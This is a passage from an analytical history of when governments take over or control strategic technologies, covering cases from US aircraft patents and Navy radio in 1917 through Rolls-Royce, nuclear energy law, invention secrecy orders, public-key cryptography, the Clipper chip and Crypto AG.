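On 23 March 1917 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body, proposed a patent pool with a royalty of 1.25 percent. The manufacturers resisted. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* reports that NACA won them over by promising large orders and threatening that the government would condemn the patents, meaning take them by law. Wright-Martin and its main rival, Curtiss, agreed in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars.

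On 24 July, the manufacturers formed an association to run the pool, which soon covered nearly 200 patents. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* notes that the agreement gave the government access to the patents without separate negotiations or long lawsuits. Each member paid a fee for every aircraft it built, according to SNAC's *Manufacturers Aircraft Association*.

Whether patents were holding up production is disputed. Ron Katznelson and John Howells, whose research *Patent Wars Sidebar* summarizes, found that aircraft production, patenting and investment were all rising before 1917. Manufacturers had repeatedly told the government that they could fill larger orders if it placed them, and a 5 percent royalty was within normal business practice. On this account, the government used its position as the dominant buyer to get the patents cheaply. If that is right, "left private" slightly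 understates the government's intervention, because the companies kept their factories but gave up much of what they had hoped to charge for their inventions.

### Why the Navy took radio but not aircraft

Neither war nor legal power can explain the difference between the two cases. Both occurred during war, and the Naval Emergency Fund Act of March 1917 allowed the president to take over factories in wartime without the owner's agreement, so the government could have seized an aircraft plant.

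The government's needs better explain why it took over radio but relied on contracts for aircraft. The Navy wanted to decide which existing radio stations transmitted and what they sent, and taking over their operation achieved that in a day. The aircraft the government wanted had not been built yet, and changing who owned the manufacturers would not have produced them. The manufacturers wanted orders, so contracts gave them a reason to expand.

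The Navy was also ready to run radio stations, because it already had almost as many of its own as it took over. Government officials had much less experience making aircraft in large numbers.

Foreign ownership probably explains less of the initial takeover than the Navy's suspicion of Marconi suggests, because the April 1917 order also covered American-owned stations, including Federal Telegraph's. Foreign ownership does help explain why the Navy later bought stations and sought a permanent monopoly, and why most of its officials dropped the monopoly plan once an American company could replace Marconi.

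Other American takeovers in the First World War fit the explanation based on need. The government took over entire railway, telegraph and telephone networks to coordinate traffic or keep service running through labour disputes, but in manufacturing it seized individual plants. It took Smith & Wesson's gun factory in September 1918 over a labour dispute, and Liberty Ordnance's plant after the company failed to deliver guns. One matched pair can't prove the explanation, but the wider pattern suggests that a government at war is more likely to take over a whole industry when it needs to coordinate existing capacity than when it needs new production.

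### Junkers and rearmament

The Nazi government took over Junkers in peacetime, while Germany was preparing for war. At the end of January 1933, the German aircraft industry employed barely more than 4,000 workers, according to Weapons and Warfare. Hugo Junkers, who had pioneered all-metal aircraft, owned one of its leading firms.

Afterburner's *Hugo Junkers* reports that the Nazi regime demanded Junkers's patents and companies within days of taking power. When he refused, officials accused him of espionage, put him under house arrest and opened criminal investigations of his businesses. In December 1933 he signed over his patents and 51 percent of the shares. The Local's *The German who built planes out of metal* (2015) likewise reports that the state forced him to give up majority stakes in the aircraft and engine companies. The government then pressed him for the remaining shares before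 he died in February 1935.

Germany's government wanted Junkers for rearmament, and because it was a dictatorship, it could use police and prosecutors instead of an emergency statute to take control. Unlike American Marconi, Junkers had no independent legislature to appeal to. France's elected government also took over aircraft makers under the threat of war, in 1936, but it passed a law and paid the owners.

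Rearmament doesn't explain why the regime singled out Junkers, since Heinkel and Dornier were important to the same air force and kept their private owners. Junkers was financially weak. Time's *Aeronautics* describes Hugo Junkers's aircraft company as close to receivership before the Nazis took power, with $5.2 million in assets, most of them frozen, against $3.1 million in debts. He was already asking the state for help. The Local also mentions a personal grievance. Junkers had once refused a test pilot job to Hermann Göring, who was in charge of German aviation by the time of the takeover.

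The German state had taken a majority of the company once before. In the mid-1920s, a venture in Russia collapsed and left Junkers unable to repay his banks, so he had to sell 66 percent of the aircraft firm to the state, Afterburner reports. He later recovered the stake. That sale happened without war or open rearmament, which suggests that financial trouble made the company vulnerable and that rearmament gave the government a reason to keep control the second time. Financial trouble made Power Jets vulnerable in much the same way.

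### How long wartime takeovers lasted

| Takeover | What the state acquired | Period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial radio, US | Operation | April 1917 – March 1920 | Owners got their stations back |
| Railways, US | Operation | December 1917 – March 1920 | Owners got them back |
| Smith & Wesson, US | Operation | September 1918 – January 1919 | Owners got the plant back |
| Junkers, Germany | Majority of shares | From 1933 | State ownership lasted until the defeat of 1945 |
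| North American Aviation, US | Operation, during a strike | June – July 1941 | Owners got the plant back |
| Brewster Aeronautical, US | Operation, after late deliveries | April – May 1942 | Owners got the plants back, with a new board |
| Power Jets, UK | The business | From 1944 | Became a state research establishment |

American seizures were short. Frankfurter's appendix, as Justia reproduces it, shows that every seizure the government made before Japan's surrender had ended by the end of 1945, except that of a state power project in Oklahoma, which the federal government returned in 1946. The list is incomplete, since it omits the radio takeover of 1917, but that takeover was also short.

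The appendix also shows that most Second World War seizures followed labour disputes. Of the eight that did not, the stated reason for five was poor management, excessive costs or late deliveries. One of these five was the seizure of Brewster, an aircraft maker. The American government did take over aircraft companies during the war, then, but only individual firms in trouble, much as Britain did.

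What the state acquired seems to predict how long a takeover lasted. When the state only operated a property, the owner kept title and could expect compensation and eventually to get the property back, but when it bought shares or assets, the former owner had nothing to reclaim. This held even within radio. The Navy gave back the stations it had only seized, but the government still owned most of the coastal stations after 1920 because the Navy had bought them. Congress at first allowed the Navy's stations to carry commercial messages for two years where private service was inadequate, and made the permission permanent in 1927.

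This pattern may partly reflect intentions, since officials who plan to keep something have a reason to buy it. Daniels certainly did.

### Taking in war and keeping after it

Governments also acquire property during wars by paying to build it instead of seizing it. During the Second World War, a US federal agency called the Defense Plant Corporation paid for new factories that private companies operated. John Snyder, who helped run the agency, later put the cost at more than $11 billion, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. Snyder said the factories included 15 or 20 aircraft plants and all of the synthetic rubber plants.

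In the Second World War, the US government may have found it easier to build factories than to seize them, because companies that resented seizure could still welcome a factory built at public expense. Wilson's *Destructive Creation*, a history of American business in that war, describes companies' hostility to war after the regulation, seizures and excess profits tax of the First World War.

After the war, no former owner had a claim to the state-built plants or the wartime atomic programme. These cases are evidence that war leads states to build and then keep technologies, not that it leads them to take technologies from private firms.

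A new war can also delay the release of property left over from an old one, as the Korean War did with the rubber plants.

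## The cost of building the technology and the cost of buying it out

By the end of the Second World War, the US government's Defense Plant Corporation owned between 10 and 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity, American Affairs reports. It acquired this share by paying for factories that companies needed for war contracts but did not want to finance themselves.

High construction costs can lead to state ownership, because if private investors cannot or will not pay for a technology, the state pays and usually wants to own the result. Once private investors have paid, high costs discourage a takeover, because the government would have to compensate them. We would therefore expect governments to own expensive technologies from the start more often than cheap ones, but to take them from private owners less often.

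### American war plants, 1940–45

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American companies had built about 30,000 in total between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939.

Officials first tried to get private companies to own the new factories. According to American Affairs, the government offered the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright a federal loan for the full cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati. The company would repay the loan only out of the price of engines sold to the Army and Navy, and it would keep the plant after the war. Curtiss-Wright still refused. The law capped its profits at 8 percent of the contract price, and the repayments would have made its profits look higher than they were. Aircraft companies also feared that military orders would stop long before the new plants had paid for themselves. Eugene Grace, who ran Bethlehem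 Steel, objected to spending "our stockholders' money" on plants that would have no commercial value.

Clifford Durr, the top lawyer at the federal lending agency that created the Defense Plant Corporation, argued that "if the Government put up the money it should own the plants." The corporation followed his plan, keeping title to its factories and leasing most of them to companies, which ran them and usually had an option to buy them later. The government would bear the loss if a factory was worthless in peacetime, while the company bore the risks of running it. Officials still call such arrangements "government-owned, contractor-operated." Companies operated a few large projects, including a $200 million steel plant, for the government's account instead of leasing them (Henderson 1946, *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*).

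*The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) puts federal spending on wartime plant at $15.9 billion. An earlier draft, *Was the Arsenal of Democracy an Engine of Mobility?* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2020), puts total spending at $20.3 billion, which makes the federal share about 78 percent. All American manufacturing capital had a book value of $39.5 billion in 1939. The draft gives a higher federal share for entirely new plants, $12.3 billion out of $13.9 billion. But the 2024 version counts only $7 billion for new plants that the government owned and contractors ran, so the split between new and expanded plants is less certain than the total.

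The federal share ranged from 41 percent in petroleum to 99.6 percent in explosives, according to Time's wartime article *Who Owns the U.S. War Plant?* Oil companies could expect to sell fuel in peacetime, but explosives makers had little use for so much extra capacity. Garin and Rothbaum found a similar difference by location. Companies would raise money to expand their existing factories, but they wouldn't finance huge plants in the remote places that the military preferred for security. The expected return seems to have mattered more than the cost of the plants.

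The government also tried to get private money into war production without owning the factories. It let companies write off the cost of defence plants against tax over five years, which covered about $6.5 billion of facilities. It also offered contracts that would repay construction costs in sixty monthly instalments, but these were less attractive because repayment could not begin until the company had finished the plant and obtained a government certificate. Curtiss-Wright went back to the federal lender for financing in 1941. The government therefore came to own factories partly because the alternatives had weaknesses.

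After the war, the government sold most of the plants that could make civilian goods. Business leaders had worried about competition from state factories, and Congress had required the government to privatize plants where possible. By early 1947 it had sold 18 large public plants for an average of about 40 percent of their construction cost, according to Garin and Rothbaum. These may well have been among the easiest plants to sell. Ford had built and run the $95 million Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan but declined to buy it. General Motors eventually bought it.

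Ordnance and ammunition plants had few civilian uses, so the government kept most of them and contractors operated them throughout the Cold War. The Defense Department still owned 79 contractor-operated plants in 1981, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

Because private investors were reluctant to pay, the government had to decide whether to give up ownership rather than whether to take it. The high construction cost did not prevent a sale, since the government was willing to sell at a large loss.

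### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The original estimate was about $148 million. In its peak year the project took 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of American GDP, which is four times the threshold for high capital intensity.

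A private company would have struggled to survive a fifteenfold rise in costs, and to raise the money in secret. The War Department, by contrast, secured nearly unlimited funding in February 1944 from congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the project.

But cost was only one reason the state built the bomb. The government was also the only possible customer, and officials would not have let a company describe the work to investors. Spending on the Apollo moon programme also peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, and the government was again the customer. Both cases suggest that high costs lead to state ownership mainly when investors see no private market that could repay them.

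### A sum for the cost of takeover

When private investors have already paid for a technology, a government can compare the cost of owning it with the cost of controlling it in some other way:

**Public cost of takeover = compensation owed + investment the state must then carry**

If ministers cared only about money, they would take over a technology when doing so cost less than getting the same result through contracts or regulation. They should subtract from the cost of a takeover any profits or sale proceeds they expect, though these are hard to predict. A contract for a hundred engines may be cheap, but it isn't equivalent to a takeover because it doesn't give the government a say over who else can buy the engines.

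Compensation depends on more than what investors originally spent. Power Jets' owners received little, partly because the state already owned the factory. Financial failure can also lower the price, since shares in a business that cannot pay its debts are worth little. How much the government must spend after a takeover depends on the technology. A finished telegraph line mostly needs maintenance, while a government that takes over an engine maker also has to fund the development of its next engine.

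### Rolls-Royce in 1971

Britain left Rolls-Royce and other strong engine makers in private hands when it nationalized Power Jets in 1944. By the late 1960s Rolls-Royce was one of three major aero-engine firms in the world. Its business then came to depend on the RB211, a large engine for Lockheed's new L-1011 airliner.

The company won the Lockheed order in 1968 with a low fixed price and a new design. The engine's carbon-fibre fan blades failed a simulated bird-strike test (Lazonick and Prencipe, *Sustained Innovation*, 2004). Engineers went back to titanium, which made the engine heavier and forced an expensive redesign. Lockheed also needed more thrust as its aircraft grew heavier. The contract imposed large penalties for late delivery.

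The British government was already paying much of the bill. It had agreed to provide up to £47 million, or 70 percent of the estimated cost of launching the engine, although its usual limit was 50 percent. In a debate reported in Hansard's *Rolls-Royce Limited*, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Anthony Barber, explained how the costs had risen:

| | Original figure | Autumn 1970 | February 1971 |
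|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of launching the engine | £65 million | £135 million | At least £170 million |
| Production cost per engine | – | £410,000 | About £460,000 |
| Contract price per engine | £350,000 | £350,000 | £350,000 |

The launching cost alone had reached about 0.3 percent of British GDP. Rolls-Royce had promised Lockheed 540 engines and would lose at least £110,000 on each. In autumn 1970 the government offered another £42 million, on condition that independent accountants checked the company's finances. The government never paid this money, because Rolls-Royce concluded in January 1971 that it could not complete the contract. On 4 February the company went into receivership, which put an outsider in charge of its assets on behalf of its creditors.

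The Conservative government had come to power promising to stop supporting failing companies, but it nationalized most of Rolls-Royce, leaving out the car business. Barber told Parliament that many Royal Air Force aircraft would be grounded without the company's engines. Many foreign air forces and about 200 airlines also depended on them, and Britain had joint military projects with other countries to protect. The government could not buy the military side alone because it shared staff and facilities with the civil side.

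The government bought the company's assets from the receiver instead of buying its shares, which would have brought all of its debts with them, including whatever it owed Lockheed for late engines. Buying the assets left those claims with the bankrupt company and let the government negotiate a new engine contract. Jeremy Thorpe, the Liberal leader, warned that this was very close to using "a legal device to avoid paying one's debts."

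The two sides did not settle the price until 1973. According to Hansard (1973), the receiver got £87.5 million for the gas turbine business, which included the aero engines. With this figure we can make a rough comparison between the takeover and keeping the old company going:

| Public cost | Keep the company going | Buy the business from the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | None | £87.5 million |
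| Further money for the RB211 | £77 million: £42 million already offered, plus £35 million of new launching costs | About £120 million |
| Production losses | At least £60 million | Smaller, because Lockheed agreed to pay more |
| Penalties under the old contract | About £50 million for a six-month delay, with no upper limit | None |
| **Known total** | **At least £187 million** | **About £208 million** |

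The £120 million comes from a technical and cost study that Lazonick and Prencipe describe, and the figures for keeping the company going come from Barber's speech. The estimates don't cover exactly the same things, so the £21 million difference means little. More importantly, the first option exposed the state to claims of unknown size, while the second gave it a business it could later sell. Ministers did not know the final purchase price in February 1971, but they knew that buying the assets would limit their liability to Lockheed.

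Buying the business cost the government much less than funding it. Hansard's *Rolls-Royce*, a 1987 debate, puts the share capital the government had invested since the takeover at £508 million. It also reports that the government had spent £537 million on the first version of the RB211 engine and recovered £334 million of that. Net public spending before the sale was therefore £711 million, about eight times the purchase price. This total excludes other research aid and military development contracts.

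The government had planned from the start for private investors to return. It put the business in a limited company whose shares it could sell without another act of Parliament, but did not sell them for sixteen years. Lazonick and Prencipe report that Rolls-Royce lost £193 million in 1983, and it became clearly profitable only in the mid-1980s. By then Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to reduce the state's role in industry. In April 1987 it offered the shares at £1.70 each, which valued the company at £1,362.5 million, according to Hansard (1987).

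The state had to put in another £283 million at the sale, equal to the company's net borrowings. This brought its outlay to £994 million, so on paper it gained nearly £370 million. But a minister valued the £508 million of share capital at £1,063 million in 1987 prices, which turns the gain into a loss of nearly £190 million, even without adjusting the engine money for inflation. John Smith, who led the opposition to the sale, thought the true public investment was nearer £2 billion. Neither total includes the value of keeping the air force flying, which was the main reason for the takeover.

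The government kept some control. Hansard (1986) describes a special share that would let it keep the company under British control. Foreign investors could hold no more than 15 percent of the shares, and the government had a say over sales of important nuclear assets or of more than a quarter of the company's assets.

Rolls-Royce is useful evidence because it was much the same company in 1944 and 1971, and its military importance was high both times. Britain left it alone during a world war but took it over in peacetime, after it became unable to pay its debts. Junkers and Power Jets also lost their independence when they were short of money, but with Rolls-Royce the government acted reluctantly and the company's own contract had caused the crisis. A strategic firm whose failure would be dangerous may therefore face takeover even if no minister set out to own it.

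### The obsolescing bargain

The American economist Raymond Vernon gave a different reason why private investment might not protect a company. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), he described an "obsolescing bargain" between multinational companies and the governments of countries where they invest. In *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004), Eden, Lenway and Schuler summarize it as a shift in power between the two over time.

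Suppose a country wants a foreign company to open a copper mine. Before construction, the company can go elsewhere, so the government offers low taxes and full ownership. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it. It will keep operating as long as it earns more than its running costs, even if it never recovers the original investment. The government can then demand higher taxes, a share of the company or the whole mine. The government's position gets stronger if local staff learn to run the mine without the company.

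Large investments can weaken private owners' position as well as protect it. High spending raises the compensation owners can ask for, but it also gives them more to lose if they refuse the government's terms. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether courts make the government pay full value.

Companies can also anticipate this. Curtiss-Wright mainly feared losing its orders, not its property, but a factory that only the government could use would similarly have left it dependent on one customer after it had spent the money. Investors who expect to lose their bargaining power have a reason not to invest, which leaves the state to pay.

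Eden (2000) notes that Vernon developed the idea for natural resources. The evidence for manufacturing is weaker. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. It found that bargaining power helped explain how governments and companies dealt with each other, but that this power did not inherently shift toward the government in manufacturing as it did in mining and oil.

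*Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* found that a company's level of technology affected how much of its foreign subsidiary it owned, while the size of the investment apparently did not. But many large projects were in countries with lenient ownership rules, which might have hidden some effect of size.

Constant reinvestment is a plausible reason for the difference. A mine may produce for thirty years after the main investment, so a government that takes it gets most of the value. If a company's product becomes outdated in three years, a government that takes the company soon has to pay for a replacement. It may also need the company's engineers, who can leave. If the takeover deters other investors, the government may also have to finance later generations of the technology.

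The bargain should therefore hold best when four conditions are met:

- The owners have already made most of the investment.
- The asset will stay useful for years without much new spending.
- The government can run it or hire people who can.
- The government doesn't need the same investors to pay for the next version.

American radio stations met these conditions quite well in 1917, but aircraft makers did not because they had not yet built much of what the government needed.

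Vernon wrote about foreign companies, whereas most of the cases compared here involve domestic ones. A domestic company usually finds it harder to threaten to invest elsewhere, which should strengthen the government's position. But the company may have more influence over legislators, and its workers can vote.

Rolls-Royce under state ownership shows how expensive reinvestment can be. In 1984 one of its directors estimated that developing a much larger engine could cost $1.5 billion or more. The company, still state-owned, instead took a 15 percent stake in a General Electric engine. Lazonick and Prencipe report that Rolls-Royce engineers later found a cheaper way to get more power out of the RB211, and the partnership collapsed in 1986. The design the government had bought in 1971 kept its value only because the company kept improving it.

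A company whose technology needs constant reinvestment can protect itself from a takeover by threatening to stop investing, but only if it has money to invest. Rolls-Royce could not make this threat in February 1971 because the costs of staying at the frontier, which would normally have discouraged a takeover, had bankrupted it. The government had to pay those costs to keep the engines it needed.

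## The need for secrecy

Governments routinely trust private companies with secrets. American firms build nuclear submarines and spy satellites under contracts that require guarded premises, and their staff must pass background checks to get security clearances, which officially permit them to see secret material. Leaking is a crime whoever the leaker works for. We therefore expect governments to accept the cost of a takeover for the sake of secrecy only where contracts, clearances and criminal law leave an important gap.

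### What a contract cannot cover

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains when such a gap matters. If a government could write a contract that covered every circumstance, it would get the same result from a private supplier as from its own employees. Real contracts are incomplete, so someone has to decide what they leave open. Economists call this power residual control, and it normally belongs to whoever owns the premises and equipment.

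The main example is a prison. Its manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), perhaps because cheaper guards are worse at the job. The manager can also put effort *i* into improving the service, which is worth β(i) after costs. Neither kind of change breaks the original contract. When the manager and the government have to negotiate over a change, they split the gain equally.

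| | Private manager | Government manager |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for cutting costs | All of c(e), with no deduction for b(e) | λ/2 of c(e) − b(e) |
| Reward for improving quality | Half of β(i) | λ/2 of β(i) |

Here λ is the share of the gain that the government would lose if it replaced its manager, so it is never more than 1. A private manager cuts costs too far because others bear the loss of quality. A government manager needs permission for any change and gets a smaller reward, so makes too little effort to cut costs or improve quality. Hart and colleagues conclude that the case for public provision gets stronger as cost-cutting does more damage to quality that a contract cannot specify. A later paper, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, disputes their assumption that government managers are easier to replace and attributes those managers' weaker incentives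 to looser budgets instead.

Secrecy looks like this kind of quality. A company that saves money on vetting or network security makes a leak more likely, but the government may not discover a leak for years and may never prove who was at fault. Suing the company would not make the information secret again.

Applying the theory this way has two problems. First, a contract can oblige a company to follow security rules that the government has not written yet, which gives the government residual control over security while the company keeps control of everything else. Second, ownership doesn't reliably prevent leaks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes Toby Ord's research on how Soviet spies undermined security even in the state-run Manhattan Project. So the theory gives a government a reason to own secret work mainly when it cannot get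 or enforce an open-ended promise from a company.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred what the Manhattan Project had built to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission owned all fissile material in the country, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private laboratories could keep smaller research facilities, but the Commission owned any fissile material they made. It had to pay them for the material and could let them keep using it.

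Congress treated uranium ore less strictly. Private companies could mine it, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it was out of the ground.

Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for making fissile material or nuclear weapons. Congress revoked existing patents of this kind and promised compensation. Anyone who made such an invention had to report it to the Commission, usually within 60 days, unless they had already described it in a patent application. A patent publicly describes how to make something, so the ban protected secrecy as well as the state's monopoly.

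Congress created a category of information called "restricted data," which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" as well as data on producing fissile material and using it for power. Information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret unless the Commission decided that it was safe to publish. A physicist with no government job could therefore create restricted data by working out a bomb design at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret." Disclosing restricted data with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty.

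According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an early version of the bill called for releasing nuclear information as liberally as policy allowed. News then broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had been after atomic secrets. By the time President Truman received the bill, its section on "Dissemination of Information" had become "Control of Information."

Congress let private companies run the Commission's plants, even though people often take the act as proof that dangerous knowledge has to belong to the state. Contractors had to accept frequent inspections, get permission before subcontracting, and obey any security rules the Commission issued. The FBI had to investigate each contractor employee before the employee could see restricted data. The Commission therefore relied on contracts, clearances and criminal law to keep information secret even in plants it owned.

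Ownership did more to control the material than to keep the knowledge secret. Someone who learns how a bomb works still needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium to build one. A government can count, guard and recover these materials, which it can't do with an idea. The act is good evidence that governments want to own scarce and dangerous materials, but much weaker evidence that keeping knowledge secret requires state ownership.

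### What the government released and what stayed closed

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. By then the United States could no longer keep the basic technology to itself, and American companies wanted to build power reactors. Congress loosened the state's monopoly in stages.

| | 1946 act | After 1954 | After 1964 | After 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | State | Private, with a licence | Private, with a licence | Private, with a licence |
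| Reactor fuel | State | State, which leased it out | Private ownership allowed | Private |
| Uranium enrichment business | State | State | State | Private company in leased federal plants |
| Nuclear weapons | State | State | State | State |
| Weapon design information | Restricted data | Restricted data | Restricted data | Restricted data |

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the U.S. Congress kept separate chapters on the control of information and on patents. Companies could now patent ways of producing fissile material, but not inventions useful only in weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission also began giving companies permits to see restricted data relevant to civilian reactors. The permits greatly changed who knew the secrets, but the Commission kept the restricted data category.

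Private ownership of the fuel took another ten years. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the new law the most significant change to atomic energy legislation since 1954. Power companies could buy fuel instead of leasing it, and from mid-1973 they had to. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) left in place the Commission's powers to regulate nuclear material and facilities and to control exports.

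The government eventually gave up ownership even of the fissile material used in power reactors. This fuel was safer to release than bomb material because it contains far less uranium-235, but the 1946 act had put both under state ownership. By 1964, Congress thought licences and inspections were enough for reactor fuel.

Enrichment was more sensitive because a plant that makes reactor fuel can in principle also make bomb material. In the 1990s the government moved enrichment into a state company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC). Federal law provided for the company's sale to private investors (U.S. Code, 2014), who bought it in 1998. The government kept the two enrichment plants and leased them to the company.

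The journalist Matthew Wald writes that USEC then tried to modernize with centrifuges and lasers and failed at both. USEC was also the American agent in a 20-year deal to buy uranium from dismantled Soviet weapons, and Wald argues that the deal delayed a decision about how to meet American needs. These failures suggest that private ownership can endanger the supply of a strategic material, but they were not failures to keep secrets.

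Enrichment methods remained restricted after the sale. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified information about a laser process that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed privately. The government used the law to keep that information secret and left the technology with the company.

The law worked less well against the press. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information. The courts never finally decided whether the state can treat private speech as born secret.

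### Secrecy orders on patents

Congress took a similar approach to private inventions in general. In both world wars the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their work secret, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended this power into peacetime. It covers even inventions "that the government does not own or control" (Federation of American Scientists, 2011).

Patent Office staff check applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence agency. If the head of the agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order, according to the Federal Register (2026). The inventor then gets no patent and can be fined or imprisoned for telling anyone about the invention. In peacetime the order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely.

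The current list is secret. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, found that the 1971 list included chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, though they may not know why officials picked their application. They can also claim compensation, but a congressional committee concluded in 1980 that this right "appears more illusory than real." One couple who invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles sued after about five years of appeals. The government lifted its orders and paid them $63,000 before a court could rule on whether the orders were constitutional.

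The government had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. *Your patent sucks*, a video on secrecy orders, gives the latest count as 6,543 and reports 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

Most orders cover work that the government did itself or paid for, so the system restricts private invention less than the total suggests. In 2024 officials issued 356 new orders, the most in the five years that the federation lists, and none was on a private inventor. At least 145 were of the mildest type, which enforces export controls but still lets the applicant file for patents in some foreign countries. Over the five years, officials imposed 76 orders on private inventors.

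A government that only wants to stop publication can issue a secrecy order, usually without paying or running anything. The inventor remains the legal owner of the invention but cannot sell it. Under the definition of takeover used here, the invention is "left private", though the inventor might reasonably see little difference between this and a takeover.

The system's main weakness is that an order arrives only after the inventor applies for a patent. Nestor argues that this problem has grown since 2013, when a change in patent law widened the exceptions for inventors who disclose their work before applying. By the time officials see an application, the invention may already be public.

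### Public-key cryptography

This happened with public-key cryptography, one of the most important inventions in the history of codes. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published a way to avoid this, in which each person publishes one key that anybody can use to lock a message and keeps private a second key that unlocks it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical method, now called RSA after their initials.

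The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that cryptography research could weaken its ability to eavesdrop. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that publishing such research might break arms export rules. The agency maintained that he had written on his own initiative. University lawyers looked into the risk, and the researchers presented their work that October anyway.

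In 1978 the NSA tried imposing secrecy orders on a voice scrambler called the Phasorphone and a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Both inventors complained publicly, and officials withdrew the orders within months. The agency then settled for a voluntary system under which researchers could send it papers before publishing them.

British intelligence had already tried complete secrecy. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, had discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, and GCHQ kept them secret until 1997. This didn't stop academics from finding the same ideas on their own within a few years of GCHQ's discovery, because outsiders could do the work with pencil and paper.

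A takeover would have achieved little after 1977. If the government had bought RSA Data Security, the company that sold the MIT method, it would have acquired some staff and an American patent that expired in 2000. But the inventors had published before applying for the patent, so they lost their patent rights in most other countries, and foreign programmers could use the method for free.

### The Clipper chip

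In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried to preserve access to private messages in another way. It proposed that makers of secure telephones use the Clipper chip, which contained a strong cipher designed by the NSA. The government would hold a spare key to every chip:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own key, and split that key into two parts.
2. Two federal agencies each stored one part.
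3. During a call, the chip sent out a short block of data that identified it and carried the key for that call in coded form.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both parts of the chip's key, decode the block and listen to the call.

The Clipper chip plan depended on contracts and incentives instead of ownership. Companies could choose whether to use the chip. The government hoped to create a market by buying Clipper telephones itself, and it promised to make products with the chip easier to export.

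Few buyers wanted the Clipper chip. Civil liberties groups objected to the stored keys, and foreign customers had no reason to choose a telephone whose calls the American government could decrypt. The cipher was secret, so outside experts could not check it properly. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could send a false identification block that the receiving chip would accept, and so use the encryption without giving the police access. Free encryption software was also spreading over the internet. The administration had given up on Clipper by 1996, and in January 2000 it removed most of the export controls on commercial encryption.

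The US government never seriously tried to own the encryption industry, though it thought the spread of strong codes was dangerous. Buying every American producer would still have left foreign producers outside its control. Banning strong encryption at home would have come closer to what it wanted than any takeover, but the government lacked the political support for a ban.

### Crypto AG

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought one encryption company, Crypto AG, in 1970. The company was based in the Swiss canton of Zug and sold cipher machines to governments. The *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the purchase in February 2020, relying on internal histories from the two agencies.

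The Americans first tried to influence what the company sold without owning it. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, made a handshake agreement with his friend William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to everyone else. The CIA later paid him to continue, and by 1967 the company was selling an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

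This arrangement depended heavily on Hagelin, who was in his late seventies by 1970, and the CIA did not trust his son to continue it. French and West German intelligence had also approached Hagelin about buying the company, but he turned them down and told the CIA. Another owner might have ended the arrangement or exposed it. The CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million, split equally, and used a law firm in Liechtenstein to hide their ownership.

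The Crypto AG case fits Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's theory better than nuclear energy does. The machines' most important quality to the agencies was that the NSA could read their messages while customers believed nobody could. No one could enforce this by contract, because a court case would have warned every customer. Nor could the agencies use a secrecy order or a licence, since Crypto AG was in a neutral foreign country. They had to either rely on Hagelin's word or hold residual control themselves.

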